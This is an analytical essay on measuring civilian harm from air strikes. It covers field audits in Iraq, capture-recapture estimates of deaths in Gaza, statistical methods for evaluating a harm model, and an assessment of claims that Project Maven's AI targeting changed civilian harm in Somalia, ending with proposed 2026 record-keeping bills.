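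Airwars' interview *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) describes how the investigators built their list. They went street by street, compared satellite images from before and after to find sites they had missed, and excluded houses that neighbours had demolished in revenge. They interviewed witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked every alleged death with local officials.

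The survey found that one in five strikes had killed a civilian. The American-led coalition's own figures showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the survey's rate was 31 times as high.

The Iraqi air force had carried out some of the strikes, so Khan and Gopal sent all 103 locations to American analysts. The analysts classed 30 as probable coalition strikes because the coalition's log listed a strike within 50 metres. Six of those 30, again one in five, had killed civilians, at least 21 in total. According to Airwars, the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths.

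If the 30 were a random sample, six deadly strikes would give a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. Even 8% is 12 times the official rate. But the coalition's 14,000 strikes covered all of Iraq and presumably included many on isolated positions, while the survey covered only built-up areas, so the factor of 31 reflects both missed deaths and a difference in targets. Other choices probably lowered the survey's rate. It left out west Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained authority to order them. It also missed children killed in the families of Islamic State members, because those families had fled or were in camps.

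Two months before the survey appeared, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend made the military's main objection to outside counts. He wrote in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com* that critics relied on "scant information phoned-in or posted by questionable sources". Of 270 allegations from Airwars, which monitors reports remotely, the coalition had judged 258 not credible. In 119 of these it had no strike nearby, and 60 were too vague to assess. The remaining 79 lacked evidence or were still under assessment.

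Khan and Gopal supplied coordinates, names and photographs, so their reports were not vague, as reports collected online can fairly be criticised for being. The absence of a nearby strike from the coalition's log is persuasive only if the log is complete. In that log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. Airwars reports that the coalition never responded to the survey's casualty allegations, before or after publication.

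Townsend also gave a much lower harm rate than Khan and Gopal's version of the official figure, saying that 0.32% of engagements had led to a credible report. Each strike contained about two engagements, so the same reports give a rate of roughly 0.7% of strikes. An auditor comparing two harm rates should first check that both count the same unit of action.

### Checking the cases the military accepted

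Azmat Khan (2021) later used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of the military's confidential casualty assessments for the *New York Times*. The military had accepted 216 of the cases as credible. Reporters visited 60 credible sites in Iraq and Syria and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed.

Unlike the 2017 survey, these visits mainly test whether the accepted entries are accurate. Most began with incidents already in the record, so they can't show how many harmful strikes the record lacks. About 37% of the credible cases had originated in ground investigations by journalists or charities, and in those cases the official death tolls roughly matched the outside ones. In the other cases, Khan found nearly twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged.

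The records were also wrong about who died and why. They mentioned dead or injured children in 27% of cases, compared with 62% at the sites reporters visited. They attributed 4% of cases to mistaking civilians for fighters, compared with 17% at those sites. A harm model trained on the official causes would therefore learn to predict harm to passers-by but give too little weight to misidentified targets. Some of the difference may come from which sites the reporters could reach, since they did not choose them at random.

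Khan's interview method is worth copying. Khan arrived unannounced, did not contact witnesses beforehand, kept the military's version private and avoided leading questions. For example, an inspector would ask whether anything had ever hit the building, not whether a bomb had killed a man pushing a cart.

Investigators had visited a site in one of the 1,311 assessments. A spokesman for Central Command said that they may be unable to reach sites in hostile territory, and that the military's numbers do not always match those of outside groups and may change.

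### Estimating missed harms from overlapping lists

When inspectors can't visit a random sample, two incomplete lists of harms can sometimes take its place. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them.

In the running example, the system's record contains 24 of the 240 harms at buildings. Suppose a hospital keeps its own list of 60, and that six harms appear on both:

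| | On the hospital's list | Not on the hospital's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system's record | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Not in the system's record | 54 | unknown | |
| Total | 60 | | unknown |

The record contains six of the hospital's 60 harms, or 10%. If it also contains 10% of the harms that the hospital missed, the total is

(24 × 60) / 6 = 240

and the unknown cell is 162. Small overlaps make the answer fragile. Four matches would have given 360 harms and nine would have given 160, so a few misspelt names can change the result by more than a hundred.

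The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a harm's chance of being on the other. If hospital staff passed cases to the system's assessors, there might be 12 matches and the estimate would fall to 120. If the hospital recorded mainly cases that the assessors had missed, there might be two matches and the estimate would rise to 720.

The assumption can fail even when nobody shares information. Suppose half of the harms are in collapsed buildings and half are in standing ones. The system records 2% of the harms in collapsed buildings and the hospital records 5%. In standing buildings, they record 18% and 45%. The lists would share about ten harms, nearly all from standing buildings, and the estimate would be about 145. Analysing the two types separately would solve this in principle, but the lists would usually have no harms in common for collapsed buildings, so the formula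 would require dividing by zero.

A further list helps with dependence. With three lists, let n₁₁₀ be the number of harms on the first two but not the third, and so on. The number on none of them is

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

This allows any two lists to be related, as long as their relationship is the same for harms on the third list as for harms off it. The data can't test that condition, and they contain no information about harms that had no chance of reaching any list, such as the death of a family with no surviving relatives.

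### Counting the dead in Gaza

Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied the three-list method to deaths between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. They used the health ministry's hospital lists, its online survey, and obituaries on social media. They fitted several models, each with different links between the lists, and averaged them to estimate 64,260 deaths from injury, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

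The ministry had counted 37,877, which is 41% below the estimate and implies a detection rate of 59%. The journal's press release, as reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, wrongly described the estimate as 41% higher than the count, when it is 70% higher. Adding 41% to the count would give only about 53,400.

The pro-Israel blog Elder of Ziyon (2025) objected that the ministry created its online survey to collect names missing from the hospital lists. The two lists would then overlap little by design, and the small overlap would inflate the estimate, as in the example with two matches. This would be a serious flaw in a two-list calculation, but it is less damaging here because the models allowed for dependence between lists, although no one can prove that they allowed for the right amount.

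In *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) also caution that two of the three lists came from the ministry, so the study was not fully independent of the official figures. They add that the intervals from plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332 deaths. Those limits imply that the ministry missed between 20% and 57% of deaths. The size of the estimated undercount therefore depends heavily on the model, but even the lower limit implies that there was one.

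Spagat and colleagues surveyed households instead of using lists. Around New Year 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households, asked who had been living there on 6 October 2023, and asked what had happened to each person. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090, which is 35% lower.

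The survey's interviewers could not enter the north, Gaza City or Rafah, so they questioned people displaced from there instead. They could not interview families with no survivors, and the estimate treats about 12,200 missing people as alive. These gaps would tend to make the estimate too low. Critics, including the demographer Sergio DellaPergola, argue that it is too high. According to BFHU's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, location data show that interviewers departed from the sampling plan, and relatives who had split into separate households may each have reported the same death. Ynetnews' *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* adds that interviewers kept mainly to the main roads.

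In The Jewish Chronicle's *How the study was supposed to work*, one critic calculates that dropping two unusual interview teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, which brings the ministry's figure within the margin of error. Spagat and colleagues had tested removing the team that recorded the most deaths, and got an estimate of 64,100. They attribute that team's results to the heavily attacked places it happened to cover. An estimate that depends this much on one or two teams should have a wider margin of error than the published one, but the recalculated figures still appear to be above the ministry's.

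UN Women's *The Cost of War in Gaza on Women and Girls* (2026) considers these two studies together with demographic modelling and puts the undercount at about 35–42%. The agreement between the survey and the lists is good evidence because they are likely to have different errors. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* also reports that recent studies found no systematic over-reporting by the ministry, which matters because false entries on a list would distort the overlap.

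A developer still could not use a 59% detection rate in a harm model, because the rate describes individual deaths across a whole territory. The developer needs the share of harmful actions that are recorded at each kind of site.

### Holding back at random

Audits improve the record of actions the system took, but the operator needs some form of experiment to learn the outcomes of actions the system never took. A system should not take an action it expects to injure someone just to improve a dataset, which rules out acting at random, the obvious experiment in most fields. It can more easily hold back sometimes when it would otherwise have acted.

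Suppose the system acts at all 6,000 open-ground sites and at no buildings. If it instead holds back at a random tenth of the open-ground sites, its propensity there becomes 0.9 for acting and 0.1 for doing nothing. An analyst can then evaluate any policy that acts at fewer open-ground sites. The propensity of acting at buildings is still zero, so the experiment doesn't provide the overlap needed to evaluate policies that act there.

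Holding back the system at some sites shows how much harm would have happened anyway. The running example assumes none, but suppose that other causes produce harm at 1% of open-ground sites. Inspectors would find harm at about 6% of the 5,400 sites where the system acted and 1% of the 600 where it did not. The difference of 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1, is the harm due to the action. Without the comparison, assessors who attributed all the harm they found to the system would train the model on a rate of 6% instead of 5%. Inspectors must search both groups of sites equally hard, or the difference will partly reflect unequal effort.

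Holding back at 600 sites avoids 30 harms but forgoes the benefits of acting. If each benefit is worth a tenth of a harm, the forgone benefits are worth 60 harms, and the experiment has a net loss equivalent to 30 harms. Where doing nothing can be dangerous, random refusals need as much scrutiny as random actions.

Random restraint also can't reveal the system's mistakes about safe kinds of site that it abandoned after an unlucky start.

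### What simulation can replace

The operator can learn something about the harm rate of forbidden actions, without taking them, by estimating its parts separately. At a building, for example, harm depends on whether anyone is inside and on what the action would do to them. Observers can measure occupancy at a random sample of sites, and engineers can estimate the effect on occupants with computer models and tests on empty structures. If observers found people in half of the buildings, and the model gave a 40% chance of harm in an occupied one, the predicted harm rate would be 20%. If the model wrongly gave a 20% chance, the predicted rate would be 10%, which is the threshold.

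A 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, shows how both parts can fail. Khan recounts that planners changed the choice of weapons until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The explosives in the factory then detonated and sent a visible shock wave more than 750 feet. Displaced families had been living in the district's abandoned houses, and as many as 70 people died. Planners could have included the stored explosives in the simulation, since these were the reason for targeting the factory, but they could have learned about the families only if somebody had watched the area or asked.

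Simulation is thus a reasonable way to model the physical effects of an action once engineers have compared its predictions with real damage, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about where people are, how they react and whether anyone reports their injuries.

### When a trial is worth its risk

Some operators may accept a few trial actions at sites of uncertain danger. Wei's analysis of selective labels shows when this pays. Let p̂ be the current estimate of the chance of a good outcome. Acting earns 1 − c if the outcome is good and loses c if it is bad, and refusing earns nothing. The value of being able to continue is

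V = max{ p̂ − c + γ[p̂V⁺ + (1 − p̂)V⁻], 0 }

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the values after one more good or bad outcome, and γ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The policy stops when the first expression is no longer positive. A 10% harm threshold corresponds to c = 0.9.

The term in square brackets is the value of what the system learns. It can justify acting even when p̂ is below c, though Wei proves that the required p̂ rises towards c as observations accumulate. The rule needs no randomness because the system treats each kind of case separately and only has to decide when to stop.

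If a new kind of site is equally likely to have a harm rate of 5% or 20%, the expected rate is 12.5%, and a system that evaluated only the next action would refuse. If the system could instead try up to ten sites, stopping for good at the first harm, it would continue past the trial 60% of the time at the 5% rate and 11% of the time at the 20% rate. Over 100 later sites, the average gain would be equivalent to avoiding about one harm. The trial itself would add almost no net loss on the same scale, because it ends quickly when the rate is 20%.

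The trial would still cause 0.65 harms on average. Most of the benefit would go to people other than those it injured, and Wei's formula does not account for this. Carrying out all ten actions regardless would cause 1.25 harms on average without changing the final decision, since even one harm in ten leaves the expected rate at 12%.

All of this assumes the operator sees every harm. If only 10% of harms were recorded, ten tries with no recorded harm would lower the expected harm rate from 12.5% to 11.9%. The system would have put people at risk and learned almost nothing, so an operator who can't inspect every trial site thoroughly should not run the trial.

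A system that is never allowed to act where it expects harm gives up these gains. Wei cites work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a fixed threshold can keep all later policies from matching the best one, whereas a policy that sometimes accepts every kind of case allows the best one to be learned. This is a strong argument for granting a few loans at random, but it is much weaker where the bad outcome is a death.

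### What gets in the way of audits

Khan and Gopal note that the coalition cited access and security as reasons for not routinely sending investigators to strike sites. Those reasons were sometimes valid, but in Raqqa, Donatella Rovera of Amnesty International visited more than 200 sites over five trips and saw American soldiers in the city. In The World's *Pentagon's civilian death count was off by a factor of 10*, Rovera says that the Pentagon waited for groups like Amnesty to investigate. The Pentagon had acknowledged 162 civilian deaths in the battle, while Amnesty and Airwars had documented more than 1,600. An operator should therefore have to explain for each site why inspectors can't go there.

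Outsiders may not know where the sites are. Khan did not receive usable coordinates for the acknowledged incidents until late 2020, after Airwars had negotiated for them for years. Checking locations against the action log also takes staff, and the coalition at first said it had too few people to check more than a handful of Khan and Gopal's locations.

Site visits are slow. Khan investigated 50 sites in Mosul in about two months, with a small team and contacts built up over years. At that pace, one team would need four months for 100 building audits. Meanwhile, evidence disappears as residents move away and machines clear the rubble. Four years or more after most of the strikes, Khan could confirm what had happened at only 27 of the 50 sites.

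Both witnesses and inspectors face danger. Survivors of an American strike could be suspected of belonging to Islamic State, so they had reason to avoid anyone asking questions. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, and inspectors who arrive early run the same risk.

Sites that inspectors can't reach are likely to differ from the rest, so the operator must not quietly replace them with easier ones. Suppose inspectors reach 80 of 100 randomly chosen buildings and find 12 missed harms. Anywhere from none to all of the other 20 could be harmful, so the overall harm rate is between 14% and 33%, before accounting for sampling error.

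A second, smaller sample can narrow this. The operator picks five of the 20 unreached sites at random and spends whatever it takes to inspect them, for example by hiring escorts, tracing former residents abroad or waiting for a ceasefire. If two of the five are harmful, the best guess is that eight of the 20 are. That makes 20 missed harms per 100 entries and a harm rate of about 22%. Five sites give only a rough estimate, but they come from the part of the record the operator previously knew nothing about.

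## Judging a claim that AI targeting changed civilian harm

Project Maven is the American military's AI programme for finding targets. Its computer-vision models pick out people and vehicles in drone and satellite images. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the results with other intelligence on one screen. The Pentagon made the system a permanent programme in March 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to an official.

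Palantir says Maven is critical to protecting civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, reports that civilian harm rose in Somalia after Maven arrived and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. To test either claim, an auditor has to compare the harm done with Maven to the harm that would have occurred without it.

### The figures from Somalia

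According to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the AI reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, from which the last row follows by division:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
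|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19.

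The change in the rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The two shares differ by six percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +17, which includes zero.

The result also depends on the cut-off date. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) mentions a drone strike on the village of Illimey in early December 2017 that allegedly killed civilians. If five people died and the strike was counted as "after", moving it to "before" would make the deaths per strike in the two periods nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.49.

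The two sides may also be arguing about different quantities. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) summarises the advocates' argument that better data and faster analysis make attacks more precise, which is a claim about each strike. But Maven is also meant to find more targets, and to find them faster. If it halved the harm per strike and tripled the number of strikes, total harm would rise by half. An auditor should therefore report both the rate and the total, and should not just adjust for the number of strikes, because Maven may have increased it.

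### What else changed in 2017

The rules for strikes changed nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2019) explains that this lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in harm.

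Strikes were already increasing before Maven's introduction in Somalia, which came a few weeks before the end of Trump's first year in office. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during that year, more than triple the number in the year before.

The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the stricter rules with nine under the looser ones. It would be better to compare March to December 2017 with the following two years, so that the looser rules applied throughout. Anyone could do this with Airwars' database, which lists strikes by date, but the result would be imprecise because nine months would contain few strikes.

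An analyst could also look for a country where the rules loosened but Maven was not introduced. If harm per strike rose just as much there, the rules would be the more likely cause. Yemen is a candidate because strikes there increased in the same year, but the analyst would first have to establish whether crews there used Maven. Iraq and Syria would not work, since Maven was introduced there in December 2017 too.

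### Who counted the strikes and the dead

Official counts can't support a comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven. The Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress its operations caused no civilian casualties in Somalia in 2017, which Amnesty International disputed after investigating five incidents. Africa Command, which runs the strikes, first admitted civilian deaths in April 2019, when it acknowledged two from a 2018 strike. An analyst who relied on these figures would conclude that strikes began killing civilians only after Maven.

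Airwars' records are much better, but their completeness may have changed over time. The Intercept (2020) describes the sources as official statements, news reports, photographs, social media and military documents obtained by journalists. Growing interest in the air war could have raised the detection rate after 2017, while greater official secrecy could have lowered it. VICE News' *The US is ramping up its secret air war in Somalia* quotes a researcher at the human rights group Reprieve who said transparency had declined as strikes increased.

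The auditor can work out how much detection would have to change to account for the recorded deaths per strike. If the true number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, the detection rate would have to be about a third higher after 2017, for example 66% instead of 50%, which is quite possible. If Maven had halved the true number and nothing else had changed, the detection rate would have to be 2.6 times as high, for example 79% instead of 30%, which is harder to believe.

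The number of strikes is uncertain too. *Appendix A* (2023), a list drawn from Airwars' data, contains 329 likely American strikes in Somalia, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. An undeclared strike that hurts nobody may never be recorded, so greater secrecy would make the recorded share of harmful strikes too high. About 67 unrecorded harmless strikes after 2017 would bring the share for that period back down to one in seven.

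Other forces also bomb Somalia. Horn Diplomat cites a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributed 64 strikes to American forces over a slightly longer period. The two counts may use different definitions of an American strike, but the gap is large enough that an auditor should check the attribution of each harmful strike in the "before" period. There are only about nine such strikes, so misattributing two would change the rate considerably.

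Published totals also depend on which reports they include. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars for a minimum of 134 to 174 alleged deaths in Trump's first term alone. Common Dreams, also citing Airwars, gives 92 to 167 for the whole period since 2007. The second range probably includes only deaths with stronger evidence. A comparison over time has to use the same standard of evidence throughout.

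Recent data will be harder to use. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes by early December 2026, but that in 2025 it stopped giving casualty estimates or assessments of civilian harm. The Pentagon still reports some harm to Congress. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes a review that accepted that attacks in Yemen in 2025 caused those deaths.

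### Whether anyone logged the AI's role

The military keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses Maven's role in individual strikes anywhere. A strike in Iraq suggests that the military may not always know what role Maven played.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command (CENTCOM), said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

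Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting, then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If that is true, the first answer is weak evidence, because investigators can't rule out AI assistance if they can't tell whether the strike was one of the AI-assisted ones. Airwars adds that the hundreds of American civilian harm assessments it has reviewed did not examine what technology was used to choose the target.

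The AI's role in a 2019 strike near Barisha, Syria, is known, but the outcome is disputed. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim of civilian harm. An analyst needs to know both the AI's role and the harm for the same strike, but in Iraq, the military accepts the harm and can't state the AI's role.

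### What the missing entry does to an estimate

The weights in off-policy evaluation depend on which action was logged, and here the "action" includes planning the strike with AI or without it. Without that entry, the analyst can't calculate the weights, and the record shows only an average of two harm rates:

h = s h₁ + (1 − s) h₀

where h₁ is the rate with AI, h₀ the rate without it, and s the share of strikes that used it. Suppose that harm followed 20% of strikes and that half of them used AI. The rate could be 0% with AI and 40% without it, or the reverse. Better casualty counts would make h more accurate but would not separate the two.

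The date a tool was introduced is a poor guide to which strikes used it, because a tool can be available without crews using it. If only a tenth of the later strikes in Somalia used Maven, and the rest were as harmful as before, the Maven strikes would need a harm rate of about 76% to raise the overall rate from 14% to 20%. A rate that high would suggest that something else had changed.

Guessing the AI's role afterwards also distorts the comparison. Suppose half the strikes used AI, the true rates of civilian harm are 10% with AI and 30% without it, and a random 30% of strikes are mislabeled as to whether they used AI. The apparent rates would be 16% and 24%, so the difference would shrink from 20 points to eight. If investigators looked for AI only after someone had died, every strike known to have used it would be deadly.

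Even a complete log may contain no suitable comparison for AI-supported strikes. Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran in 2026. The few others were probably unusual, perhaps because they were urgent or had simple targets, so there would be poor overlap between the two groups. The campaign included a strike on a girls' school in Minab, where Iranian authorities reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths. An initial American inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, but the Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played.

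### What each side has shown

Shabibi's analysis supports the claim that strikes and documented civilian deaths in Somalia rose after December 2017. Its evidence that harm per strike rose is weaker, and it does not show that Maven caused either increase. It is fair to say that the public record contains no evidence that AI reduced harm, but Maven could have reduced harm while looser rules increased it by more.

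The advocates have mostly offered evidence of speed. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the agency in charge of Maven, said that 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Moore also described the benefit of algorithms as speed, and neither statement included a comparison of civilian harm with and without AI. The Pentagon hasn't published such a comparison either, but this isn't strong evidence that Maven is harmful, because staff who can't tell which strikes used AI couldn't make one.

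The technology's accuracy figures also can't establish whether it changed civilian harm. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. The effect on civilians also depends on which mistakes the models make and whether analysts catch them. The Barisha strike shows how a detection can lead to a strike that might not otherwise have happened, but a detection could also alert a crew to an approaching bus in time to hold fire.

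The military could get better evidence on the claim about precision without ordering more strikes. It could take archived footage of sites where ground investigators later established who was present, randomly assign planning teams to review it with or without Maven, and compare how many civilians each group missed. This would not test whether faster planning leads to more strikes.

### What a strike log would have to contain

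Several bills of 2026 would require records of military AI. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in June, has a detailed list. The table compares it with the fields an analyst would need:

| Field | Purpose | In Kelly's bill? |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier across the targeting, strike and casualty files | Links the AI's role to the outcome | No |
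| What each AI tool contributed, and its version | Separates detecting a vehicle from ranking a target | Partly: "target selection data" and "decision logic" |
| What the operator did with the output | Shows whether anyone checked or overrode it | Yes |
| The same record for strikes planned without AI | Provides the comparison | No |
| Proposed targets that nobody struck | Shows whether AI changed which strikes took place | Only if the choice broke the commander's intent or the rules |
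| Why staff used the tool, or the probability if chosen by lot | Provides the propensity | No |
| Rules of engagement and level of approval | Separates Maven's effect from a change in the rules | Not explicitly |
| Predicted civilian harm | Allows calibration | No |
| Civilian outcome, who reported it, and how anyone checked | Provides the outcome and an idea of the detection rate | No |

The bill would require records "to the maximum extent practicable", and only enough to review compliance with the bill itself. It would also create an incident repository for malfunctions, unintended behaviour and near misses, a list that does not include civilian deaths. If a system worked as designed on outdated intelligence and the strike killed a family, staff might not have to report it. The repository would also leave out strikes without incidents, which are needed to calculate a rate. The bill would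 set up an office to coordinate civilian harm assessments, but would not require it to link them to the AI records.

The Senate Armed Services Committee added related provisions to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes requirements to record target selection data and logic, and an incident repository. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon might argue that Maven is exempt because it recommends targets and people fire the weapons.

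The House version avoids that ambiguity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes its provision for Pentagon guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the defence bill by mid-October 2026. These were still proposals, so an auditor can't assume that any strike log already follows them.

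One of the missing fields should be easy to add. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. If targeting staff had copied that disclosure into the strike file, with the strike's identifier, CENTCOM could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

### Whether fielded systems learn from their own damage assessments

The published accounts of Maven discussed here describe models that learned to recognise objects in drone footage. None describes a harm model that retrains on damage assessments from strikes it helped to plan, though such a system could be in use and kept secret. Arkin's ethical adaptor did respond to damage assessments, but it was a prototype and did not change its damage estimator.

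Developers may well build such a system. The Coons–Reed bill would require tests of whether AI algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data to correct unintended behaviour. If developers took their training labels from official assessments, they would label the Barisha strike as a correct vehicle detection with no civilian harm.
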